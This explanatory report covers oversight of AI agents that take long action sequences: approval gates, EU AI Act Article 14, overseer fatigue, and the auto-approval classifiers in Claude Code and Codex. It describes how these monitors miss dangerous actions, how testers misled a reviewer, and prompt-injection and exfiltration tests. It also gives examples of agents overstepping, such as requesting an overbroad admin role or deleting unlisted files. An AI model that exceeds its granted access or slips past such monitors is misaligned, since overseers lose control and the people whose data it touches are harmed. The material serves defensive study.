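# Human oversight of AI agents that take long sequences of small actions

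## Agent actions, approved sequences and the places a check can stand

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools. An action is a single operation, such as a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), a click, a file edit or a sent message. A trajectory is the ordered record of all the actions in one run and their results. Human oversight of agents means that people, or software they have set up for the purpose, examine some of this activity and can stop or correct it.

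A person can read a chatbot's answer before acting on it. An agent acts directly on files, accounts and databases, sometimes hundreds of times for one request, and few people will review each action as carefully as they would a single answer. Someone therefore has to decide who or what checks the actions, and at what point.

### How one request becomes a long run

The user gives the agent a goal, such as moving the customer database to new tables, and perhaps some constraints, such as losing no data. The agent then works in a loop. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a survey of agents that operate ordinary software, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) write this loop as a policy π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c). At step t the agent receives an observation oₜ, such as a screenshot or the output of the last command. It updates its internal state hₜ and chooses an action aₜ based on the goal g and the constraints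 c. The action changes the software, and the agent observes the result at the next step.

The agent's observations are always partial. A window may have changed since the screenshot, or a permission prompt may appear after the agent has formed its plan, so the agent cannot write out every action in advance. If a command fails, for example, the agent may read a log, edit a setting and try again, which turns one line of the plan into four actions.

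*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes long agent tasks as often spanning 30 steps and 10 to 30 minutes, which is one to three actions a minute.

The number of actions an agent takes is a poor guide to how dangerous they are. A single click can confirm a destructive operation, as Chen and colleagues point out. A shell command combines many small steps into one and usually carries more direct authority over files, networks and processes than a click does. A reviewer who sampled every tenth action would be as likely to inspect a command that lists a folder as one that empties it.

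### How long runs now last

The usual measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports the length of task at which each model has an even chance of success. METR pays skilled people to attempt software tasks, takes the geometric mean of their successful times, fits a logistic curve to the agent's success rate against those times, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. In May 2026 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned the same day that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) had given part of the reason in March, which is that the results depend increasingly on choices in the analysis as models come close to exhausting the task suite. Correcting one modelling mistake had cut the horizons of recent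 models by up to 20%.

The sixteen-hour figure measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person, not by how long the agent runs. Agents typically finish the tasks they are able to do several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. Adding more separate problems doesn't lengthen the horizon, since METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. This matters for oversight because a reviewer can check separate jobs one at a time, but in a long debugging task each fix exposes new problems, and a late action makes sense only to someone who knows the earlier ones.

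In November, METR published a newer update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on work that called for judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That figure was relayed through several sources, so it supports little more than the claim that models can complete increasingly long tasks.

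Agents seem to find real work harder than METR's benchmark, which uses self-contained tasks that software can score. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how well agents do on the company's own research. Between March and October, their unaided success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses a stricter standard of 80% success. He estimates that agents meet it on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the figure upward, and about nine minutes at Google, compared with four hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's chart. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the task, and an expert on the project would be quicker. Even so, people at OpenAI already give agents jobs of several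 hours on which they fail more often than they succeed.

They also hand over many at once. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that agent activity at OpenAI grew from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour "agent workdays" per researcher per day. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at the same time. The 5.7 workdays amount to about 46 hours of agent work, which would contain roughly 2,700 to 8,200 actions at one to three actions a minute, though coding agents may well work at a different pace from the agents that Zhou and colleagues had in mind. Whatever the exact number, one person cannot watch all of these actions as they happen.

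### A database migration in seven steps

A single example will serve throughout. A company wants to move its service from old database tables to new ones, and it authorises an agent to carry out seven steps:

1. Make the service read-only, so that users can look at data but not change it.
2. Back up the old tables.
3. Test-restore the backup, that is, rebuild the data from it somewhere harmless to confirm that it works.
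4. Copy the old tables to the new ones.
5. Compare checksums, short values computed from the data that differ if the copy differs from the original.
6. Switch the service over to the new tables.
7. Delete the old tables.

The order of some steps matters. Step 1 must come before steps 2 and 4, because a backup or copy made while users are still writing would miss some of their changes. Step 2 must come before step 3, step 4 before step 5, and step 5 before step 6, so that nobody relies on an unchecked copy. Steps 3 and 6 must both come before step 7, because deletion removes the original.

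An approved sequence is a set of steps like this, authorised before the run, with limits on their order. It is looser than a script. Step 1 has to come first and step 7 last, but the agent may interleave the backup and its test with the copying, checking and switching. The limits allow ten of the 5,040 ways to arrange seven steps. In one of these, 1-2-4-5-6-3-7, the agent does the test restore just before the deletion.

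A step can also consist of many actions. If the database has 60 tables, the agent may issue 60 copy commands and then compute 120 checksums, not counting failed attempts and log files. The seven-line plan the company approved will therefore produce a trajectory of several hundred actions.

### Three places for a check, and two ways to be wrong

A check before the run examines the plan. For the migration, a database engineer reads the seven steps and checks for missing limits. This takes little effort, since one reading covers every action that follows, and it can catch a bad idea before the agent touches anything. But it cannot cover problems the agent discovers during the run, such as a full disk, and the agent can depart from a plan everyone agreed was sound.

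During the run, a checker can examine either the next action by itself or the trajectory so far. Only a check made during the run can stop a particular deletion. However, Chen and colleagues note that a short delay between the check and the action can lead the agent to act on conditions that no longer hold. Zhou and colleagues found that most commercial agents rarely ask users to confirm intermediate steps and leave confirmation to the end.

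A check after the run examines the record, and software can do some of this work. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* presents AgentRx, a framework that looks for where a run went wrong and why. Microsoft reports that AgentRx located failures more accurately than methods that simply prompt a language model, by 23.6 percentage points. A diagnosis helps with repairs and with the next run, but it does not restore deleted data. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists deleting or overwriting data among irreversible actions, along with financial transactions and sent messages. Partnership on AI argues for layers of controls, saying that no single control can catch every problem.

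A checker at any point can fail by letting a harmful action through or by stopping an acceptable one. The catch rate is the share of harmful or wrong actions it stops, and the false alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions it stops. The table gives invented figures for two checkers on the same work, which contains 10 harmful actions and 1,000 acceptable ones.

| Checker | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Harmful actions stopped | Acceptable actions stopped | Share of stops that were justified |
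|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90% | 10% | 9 of 10 | 100 of 1,000 | 9 of 109 (8%) |
| Lenient | 60% | 1% | 6 of 10 | 10 of 1,000 | 6 of 16 (38%) |

The strict checker stops three more harmful actions but also causes 90 more needless halts. That may be worthwhile if the harmful actions are irreversible deletions. It looks worse if a person has to answer every halt and begins to approve actions without checking them (approval fatigue). The problem grows when harm is rarer. If the work contained one harmful action instead of ten, the strict checker would still stop 100 acceptable ones, and fewer than one stop in a hundred would be justified. A checker that blocked everything would catch every harmful action, so a buyer can learn very little from a high catch rate quoted without its false alarm rate.

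### Five ways to depart from the sequence

Suppose the agent skips the checksums in step 5 and goes straight to step 6, switching the service to the new tables. Every command it has issued belongs to an approved step, so there is no bad command to stop. The fault becomes detectable when step 6 begins before step 5 is complete. Step 6 is then an out-of-sequence action, meaning one that is taken before the steps it depends on are complete or that is not in the approved sequence. If the agent instead omits the final deletion, no later step reveals the omission, and only a check after the run will find it.

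In the opposite case, the agent adds a step. For example, the disk fills up during the copy, and the agent frees space by deleting a folder of archived invoices that the plan didn't mention. A checker with the list of seven steps can easily flag this deletion, but it can also flag almost any other unlisted action. If it halts an agent for looking up the size of a table, it has raised a false alarm. Whoever writes the sequence therefore has to say which unlisted actions are acceptable, such as those that only read data.

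The harm from repeating a step depends on when the agent repeats it. Copying the old tables a second time before the checksums wastes some time. If the agent repeats the copy after the switch, when users have begun to write to the new tables, it can overwrite their latest changes with old data. The order limits do not forbid this, because everything that step 4 depends on is complete. The approved sequence also needs a rule against repeating the copy after the switch.

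The agent may also apply the right step to the wrong object. For example, it could reach step 7 in the right order but delete the new tables instead of the old ones, whose names differ only by a suffix. Chen and colleagues observe that a small icon, checkbox or command argument can have disproportionate consequences, and here an error of a few characters turns a routine clean-up into the loss of the live database. A checker that verifies only the type of step and its position would allow this, so the approval has to name the tables.

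The remaining case, a step taken too early, is the hardest to see. The agent follows the order 1-2-4-5-6-7-3 instead of the permitted 1-2-4-5-6-3-7, so it deletes the old tables (step 7) before it tests whether the backup can be restored (step 3). The company approved the deletion, and the command correctly names tables that the service no longer uses. Then the test restore fails because the backup file is incomplete. A week later, someone notices that the new database lacks a table. That table was missing from the list the agent used for both copying and checksums, so the checksums matched. The table can't be recovered because the old copy is gone and the backup is useless.

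The deletion command reads the same in the safe case and the dangerous one. Deleting early is a cumulative violation, meaning a breach that shows only when an action is read together with earlier ones. A person who is asked whether to delete the old tables, and who remembers approving that step, has good reason to agree unless the prompt also shows that the test restore has not yet been done. In most runs the backup will be sound and the early deletion will do no visible harm. Someone who judges the run by its result will then call it a success, and the agent may delete early again next time.

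### The positions and the questions

There are four competing positions on how to guard against such departures. Supporters of human approval want the agent to stop before each consequential action, such as the deletion, until a person allows it. Supporters of automated checking want software, often another language model, to examine every action and allow it, block it or refer it to a person. Supporters of whole-sequence checks want to compare the agent's trajectory with the approved steps and their limits, and some propose algorithms that enforce the order of the steps. Supporters of second-person verification want someone who did not order, perform or first approve a step to confirm it.

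The choice among them depends on four factual questions. How much does human checking decline as prompts and hours add up? Can people find an error in a long record of actions when nothing marks where it is? Does a second check add protection, or does it tend to miss the same errors as the first? And how often should an agent ask a person, when each question takes time and attention but a mistake can spread during any stretch that no one examines?

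## The case for a person approving each consequential action

Supporters of human approval usually want a person to check only the few actions with serious consequences. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance for companies that build agents on Amazon's cloud platform, warns that sending every action to a reviewer leads to approvals without real scrutiny, while sending none puts no limit on the agent's autonomy. The position therefore depends on identifying the consequential actions and on having a reviewer who can tell a good request from a bad one.

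### How an approval gate works

An approval system first needs a rule for which actions require a person's approval. AWS recommends applying the rule with ordinary rule-based software that considers the type of action, its target, and signals such as the time of day or a recent anomaly. A language model may be used to suggest how risky an action is, but fixed rules should recheck the suggestion, because an attacker could plant text that leads the model to label a dangerous request low-risk.

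Suppose the agent in the migration proposes to delete the old tables. The rule classifies deletion as high-risk, so the run halts and the software issues a token that identifies the paused job. An approval application shows the database engineer the tool the agent proposes to use (a delete command) and its arguments (the table names). She allows or refuses the action. The application sends back the token with her answer, and the run continues or takes another path. A log records her identity, the operation, her decision, and when she received and answered the request.

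If the reviewer doesn't answer within a time limit, the software passes the request to another reviewer or applies a safe default, usually blocking the action. The effect of waiting depends on which action needs approval. The company pays for some extra storage while the agent waits to delete the old tables, but users cannot save any changes while it waits to switch the service over. Conditions can also change during a long wait, which is the gap between check and action that Chen and colleagues describe, so the software should confirm that the old tables are still unused before it acts on an approval given hours earlier.

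The halt achieves little if the engineer can't see the information she needs. If the prompt shows only the tool and its arguments, she can't catch a deletion that comes too early. AWS lists such prompts among common mistakes and recommends showing reviewers the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences. A companion page, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, adds the execution history. If the engineer reads that history, she can notice that step 3 is missing.

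The two AWS pages differ on how much a person should review. Under the first, low-risk writes need one reviewer. Under the second, low-risk, reversible actions run freely, an operator is notified of medium-risk ones, and only high-risk or irreversible actions need approval. Copying 60 tables could therefore produce 60 prompts under the first page and none under the second.

A company can also reduce the 60 prompts to one with a persistent trust grant. The reviewer approves a pattern once, and matching actions then run without further prompts. AWS says each grant should be tied to a specific command, parameter shape or resource, and reviewers should be able to revoke it. In the migration, a sound grant would cover copying the named old tables to the named new ones before the switch. A grant for all copy commands would also let the agent repeat the copy after the switch.

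### What the person can do at the gate

Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, has two approval designs. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* illustrates them with an employee who asks a human-resources agent for three days of leave. The agent can look up the leave balance without asking. Booking leave changes a database, so the developer turns on user confirmation, one of the two designs, and the employee sees the request with buttons to confirm or reject it.

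Under return of control, the agent prepares the booking and hands it to the application, which shows the employee an editable form. If she notices that her leave starts on a Sunday, she can correct the date, and the application then submits the booking itself. The application's own checks become more important because the employee can also introduce errors. The agent has checked the original three days against her balance of five, but if she changes the three to 100, only the application can reject the booking.

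AWS closed the service to new customers on 30 July 2026, but existing agents keep running, according to its *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*. The service's successor, AgentCore, keeps the same pause, in which the agent calls a tool, the run stops, and the customer's own code handles the person's answer.

Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, gives the user more chances to intervene (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). The agent shows its plan as a list of plain-language steps, which the user can edit and must accept before anything runs. If the agent needs a new plan partway through, it asks for approval again. The user can also pause the run at any time, take over the browser, and hand it back.

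Magentic-UI's approval gate, the action guard, relies on labels that the developer gives to each type of action. Uploading a file is labelled as always irreversible, so it needs the user's approval, while scrolling is labelled as never irreversible and doesn't. A button click is labelled as possibly irreversible, and a language model decides whether to ask the user. Since a click can do almost anything, many dangerous actions will be clicks, which the user can review only if the model recognises the danger. AWS's advice would add a fixed rule as a backstop to the model's decision.

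| Design | What the person can do | Who acts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock user confirmation | Confirm or reject one action | The agent |
| Bedrock return of control | Edit the parameters, then submit or reject | The application |
| Magentic-UI plan editing | Rewrite the plan and accept it before the run | The agent |
| Magentic-UI takeover | Pause the run and operate the browser | The person, until they hand control back |
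| Magentic-UI action guard | Approve or refuse one action | The agent |

A choice between yes and no can be too narrow. In an interview study of Magentic-UI, four of the 12 participants wanted a third option at the action guard's approval prompt, and return of control offers something close to that.

Other platforms have similar designs, which commonly pause the agent before a consequential action, give a person structured information, and wait for an explicit decision before resuming. The Agent Development Kit's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools* describes tools that pause until a person or a supervising system answers yes or no or supplies structured data. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the reviewer approve, edit or reject a single tool call. OpenAI designed Operator, an early browser agent, to ask before actions with real-world consequences, to require active supervision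 on sensitive sites such as email, and to decline some high-risk tasks. This agreement among competitors shows that companies can build approval steps and think customers want them, but it is much weaker evidence that reviewers catch bad requests.

### Why supporters want a person there

A user's instructions never contain everything the user cares about. The company told its agent to lose no data from the database, but nobody thought to mention the folder of archived invoices, which the engineer knows the auditors will ask for. Software can compare an action with written rules, but supporters argue that it can't compare the action with a wish nobody wrote down. In a milder case from Mozannar and colleagues, the agent plans to look for a laptop charger on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells it.

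The same paper offers some evidence that such knowledge helps. Mozannar and colleagues had a language model play the user and gave it a human-written plan for each task, which the agent did not have. The agent's success on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, rose from 30.3% to 51.9%, although the agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks. Part of the gain may come from the simulated user supplying the final answer when the agent gave none, which happened in 18% of tasks. The experiment provides less evidence about whether a real person would apply such knowledge when asked to approve a deletion.

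The engineer also brings different experience, partly from restoring broken databases. A checker built on another language model may have been trained on much the same text as the agent, and so may accept the same bad plan. She is also less exposed to instructions aimed at the agent. Chen and colleagues point out that an agent's observations mix the user's wishes with text from strangers. In *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function*, AWS warns that a Bedrock agent will comply with instructions it finds in the material it retrieves, and recommends user confirmation for this reason. If a hidden instruction tells the agent to email the customer table to an outside address, the engineer can ask why a migration needs to send email. She might still be fooled if the agent repeats the attacker's explanation, so the approval prompt has to show the real tool and arguments alongside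 the agent's account of them.

Requiring approval also makes a person responsible for each consequential action. That person can explain the decision, answer for it, and lose the authority to make the next one, while software can't bear consequences in this way. The log records who approved each action, and supporters expect people to examine a request more carefully when their own name will be on it.

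The argument is strongest for irreversible actions, because wrongly approving one can destroy data, while wrongly refusing one only causes a delay. As a hypothetical example, suppose an engineer spends two minutes on each approval prompt and stops half of the harmful requests. If a wrongful deletion destroys 500 hours of work, asking her saves time on average as long as more than one deletion in 7,500 is harmful. If a faulty copy takes ten minutes to redo, asking her saves time only if more than 40% of copies are faulty. This is why supporters call for approval of consequential actions rather than every action. The calculation assumes she catches half of the harmful requests, but that rate may fall over a long day of prompts.

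### What Article 14 asks of human oversight

European law gives this position some support. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The article would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants but not one that moves an ordinary company's database.

The text that the European Commission publishes as *Article 14* requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to deliver it in a form that lets overseers understand its capacities and limits, monitor its operation, detect anomalies, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces a further paragraph that lets the provider identify oversight measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to put in place. Apart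 from a two-person rule for certain biometric systems, Article 14 describes what overseers must be able to do and leaves the procedure open. A company could meet it with approval prompts, with live monitoring and a stop button, or with some combination.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the Act's term for people's tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of this duty, argues that the Act concentrates on providers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that regulators will find the duty hard to enforce. For instance, a provider can put a warning on the approval screen, but if the deployer gives one engineer 300 prompts a day, she may be aware of the bias and still have no time to resist it.

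The high-risk duties do not bind anyone yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that the AI Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027. For systems embedded in products, the trade association Leaseurope gives 2 August 2028.

### How agents may weaken their overseers

Warning people about automation bias will not be enough if overseeing an agent makes them worse at oversight. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that it does. They accept that agents need human oversight, but say that current designs damage the abilities it requires.

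The argument begins with the load on the user, who has to pursue their own goal while also approving actions, judging the agent's choices and foreseeing the consequences. The agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them, so people fall back on rules of thumb. Because these usually work, people have little reason to stop using them. The agent also does the tasks that would have built or maintained users' skills, so users become less able to judge its later requests.

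This rests on an argument that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made in 1983 about what she called the ironies of automation. People who control a process by hand stay in practice. Once a machine takes over, they lose that practice but must still step in when the machine fails, often in the hardest and least familiar conditions. For example, an engineer who has restored many databases may be suspicious of a backup that finishes too quickly, while someone who has only approved an agent's restores may not know how long one should take.

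Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's reactions to judge and train their systems. Tired users tend to approve confident summaries and simple plans quickly. If developers count those approvals as success, training will make summaries more confident and plans simpler, which unintentionally makes oversight harder.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. In the most relevant study cited, experienced developers overseeing coding agents assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. This is a risk for designs such as Magentic-UI's, since a user who has accepted a good plan may stop checking whether the agent follows it. Other evidence is less directly relevant and includes users' own reports and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

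The paper's slogan, "oversight degrades the overseer", also combines two problems that may need different remedies. People slowly lose skill when an agent does the work, and they lose attention during a long session of approvals. An engineer who still runs half of her migrations by hand might keep all her skill but approve actions carelessly at the end of the day. Practice would help maintain skill, while rest or fewer prompts would help with attention.

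Mitchell and colleagues expect the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent acts while the person tries to keep track of a plan in progress. They also reject the suggestion that better explanations will solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong or can increase misplaced trust. They add that no improvement to the screen will deal with fatigue from a long shift.

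### Supports for the person at the gate

They propose giving overseers' needs the same importance as the agent's capability, and they suggest several ways for developers to deliberately slow down approval. One is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they accept an answer. The engineer would record her own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation. If she has to write down what must be finished before the old tables can be removed, she is more likely to think of the test restore and look for it. The screen could also prompt her at high-stakes moments to state what assumption her approval rests on, or it could show several options instead of one recommendation.

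Other supports could save her attention for decisions that need it. The agent could finish all 60 copies and present them as one batch, after software has compared the checksums. Developers could also monitor how she reviews requests. She may have stopped reading closely if her review times fall while her approval rate stays the same, or if she spends no longer on complex requests than on simple ones. Developers could test this more directly by planting errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, provided the system blocks any planted deletion even if she approves it. Mitchell and colleagues concede that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may change how they work just to score well on it.

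Mitchell and colleagues want deployers to have overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI, and to train them to question fluent output and notice when their own attention is fading. Breaks, rotation between tasks and shared shifts would limit fatigue. The person who approves an action should have the expertise to judge it and should not gain from its approval, and managers should drop output targets that penalise careful review. Breaks, audits and planted errors don't depend on the overseer's judgement at the moment of approval, so they can still help when that judgement is failing.

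This position paper does not test these supports on people who oversee agents. Some of the ideas come from earlier research, while others are new, such as tracking whether overseers ask for more information as the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI, but that users may like such designs less. A company that sells a smooth product therefore has a commercial reason to remove the feature that makes people think. A useful trial for agents would compare how many early deletions people catch with and without a forced judgement, and would run long enough to show whether the forced judgement itself becomes a habit.

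### Responsibility without control

An approval log can also harm the person it names. Suppose the engineer approved the early deletion at 16:02, and a table is now missing. The log shows her name beside the command, but it may not show that this was her two-hundredth prompt of the day, that the screen didn't mention the missing test restore, or that her manager had complained about delays. She takes the blame for an outcome she had little power to prevent, while her approval protects the people who designed the prompt and set her workload. Mitchell and colleagues say that the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on users, and fear that users will certify actions whose consequences they cannot anticipate.

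Supporters of approval can reply that this describes a badly designed approval step. If the engineer has the relevant history, enough time, the skill to judge the request and real authority to refuse it, she can fairly be held responsible for approving it. When those conditions are missing, a good log helps investigators establish who else is responsible. AWS advises companies to store the full context of each decision, record when the request arrived and when the reviewer answered, and check the results for signs of fatigue. An investigator with that record could see that the prompt omitted the test restore, or that the engineer had four seconds to answer, and could hold the designer or the manager responsible.

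The reply is convincing where a company keeps such records and lets someone independent read them. Supporters who make it must also accept a limit on their proposal. If a company can't give its reviewers enough time and information, it has to send them fewer requests or find another way to check the rest.

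## The case for an automated check on every action

An automated checker can take over most approvals that would otherwise go to a person. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user before most commands and file edits. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that from 14 August new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode, in which a model answers those requests in the user's place. On 22 October, it added that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same plans the following week.

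### One command through auto mode

Suppose the migration agent runs in Claude Code and issues the command that deletes the old tables. Claude Code first compares the command with permission rules written by the user or the company. If a deny rule matches, Claude Code blocks the command. If an ask rule matches, it stops and asks a person, even in auto mode. A narrow allow rule lets a matching command run at once. Auto mode suspends very broad allow rules, such as one that permits any Python script, because otherwise the commands that could do the most damage would never reach the checker.

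Claude Code lets the agent read and search files without a further check because these actions change nothing. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder because developers can review those edits through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder, go to a model that Anthropic calls the classifier. According to Anthropic, the classifier is Claude Sonnet 5 by default, though some sessions fall back on the model that runs the agent.

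Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks actions in two stages. In the first, it gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reads the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of acceptable actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 such actions from real sessions.

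The classifier applies its rules in a fixed order, which Anthropic sets out in the configuration guide:

1. Hard-deny rules block an action whatever the user has asked for.
2. Soft-deny rules block destructive actions unless an exception or the user's request clears them.
3. Allow rules supply the exceptions.
4. A user's message can clear a remaining soft block if it directly and specifically describes the action.

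The deletion would probably match a soft-deny rule against irreversible loss. A request to "tidy up the database" would not be enough to allow the deletion, but the company's seven-step plan probably would be, because it names the old tables and says to delete them.

The built-in hard-deny rule covers data exfiltration, meaning sending code or secrets somewhere they don't belong. A user who wants to do this anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Companies can add their own hard-deny rules in ordinary prose, but the classifier still has to recognise that an action falls under one. For something that must never happen, Anthropic recommends a deny rule in the company's managed settings, which takes effect before the classifier runs.

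### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's commands and the project's file of standing instructions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes command output, where hostile instructions usually arrive. A separate probe scans that output and warns the agent if it finds an apparent attempt to hijack the run.

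Anthropic tried giving the classifier other inputs. When it also received the agent's explanations and the command output, it did worse on the set of real dangerous actions. When it received only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly requested.

In the migration, the classifier could in principle detect an early deletion, because its input includes the plan and shows that no test-restore command came first. Detection would be much harder if the agent ran the test restore and it failed. The classifier does not receive the output showing the failure, so the deletion would appear to follow a completed step. Anthropic now gives the classifier a few facts about the agent's environment, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work, but neither indicates whether a backup is sound.

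Delegation creates a similar gap. When one agent hands a job to another, the second agent receives the instruction as if a user had written it, so everything in it looks authorised. Auto mode therefore runs the classifier when the first agent delegates the job. It runs the classifier again on the second agent's whole history when the results come back, but this later check only adds a warning.

### The second attempt and the return to a person

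When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code sends the reason back to the agent and tells it to find a safer approach without working around the block. The migration agent might run the missing test restore and then propose the deletion again. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to grant a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked the command because the role went far beyond the request.

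Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If nobody is there to answer, as in an unattended script, it ends the process. An action also does not run if the classifier produces no verdict.

The limit of twenty blocks would be a nuisance with a less accurate checker. At the 0.4% false alarm rate, a run with 1,000 checked actions would produce about four needless blocks. At the first stage's 8.5% rate, needless blocks alone would reach the limit and bring a person back after roughly 235 actions.

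### How Auto-review differs

OpenAI released a comparable checker for Codex, its coding agent, in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox, an area where it can edit chosen folders and run local commands but usually can't reach the network. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a separate agent reviews only the actions Codex asks to take outside the sandbox. If the company's database is on another server, the deletion needs network access and would normally go to the reviewer. If the database is a file in a folder that Codex can edit, the deletion runs without review.

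| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a check | An action that no rule or exemption settles | A request to cross the sandbox boundary |
| Agent's explanations | Removed | Included, apart from hidden reasoning |
| Command output | Removed | Included where relevant |
| Repeated blocks | Manual approval after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The current turn stops after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
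| User's override | State the intention and let the agent retry | Approve one retry of the exact action, which the reviewer can still refuse |

Auto-review could detect the failed test restore because its reviewer can read the output and run read-only checks, although OpenAI says it rarely runs them. The same access exposes the reviewer to misleading text that auto mode's classifier never receives. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers at OpenAI found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

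### Why supporters want software to check

Software can check the sixtieth copy command as fully as the first, against the same rules, at any hour. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode's block rate stayed flat as sessions grew longer, while the testers' fell. Supporters can fairly say every action gets some kind of check, though for many actions it is a fixed rule or a sandbox boundary, and no model evaluates the action.

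Automated checking also leaves people with far fewer questions to answer, so they have time to read each one. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would have interrupted someone under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of those and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

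This can reduce the work a false alarm creates for people. The strict checker in the earlier table looked burdensome because a person might have to answer every halt. If the agent can resolve most halts itself, by rewording a command or choosing a narrower one, a company can use a stricter checker without overloading its staff.

Supporters also argue that automated checking should be compared with how people actually supervise agents, since many users have already stopped approving actions individually. Anthropic says that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its internal users allowed every command that began with "python". For these users, the alternative to an imperfect checker is almost no checking. The argument is weaker for engineers who read each request carefully, and Anthropic concedes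 that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for them.

### Tests with planted attacks

The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, about nine of which got through, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. In one case, it treated a user's request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. It could easily make the same mistake with the early deletion in the migration, because the company did approve that step.

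Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later tested the classifier in a two-week pilot. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding runs, covering broad failures, data exfiltration and safety-related threats. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context about the environment. Apollo then retested the classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The classifier now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but it also missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

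The miss rate across all attacks fell from 12% to 7%. These include the attacks Anthropic used to strengthen the classifier, so the retest on unseen attacks is better evidence that the improvement generalises. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were designed to find weaknesses. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include a false alarm rate for the strengthened classifier, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from blocking more actions of every kind.

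Anthropic commissioned another test from Trajectory Labs, this one on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, did not share them with Anthropic, and ran each ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as financial fraud or the loss of sensitive data.

| Agent and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
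|---|---|
| Claude models, auto mode | 0% |
| Claude models, permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, full access | 19.03% |

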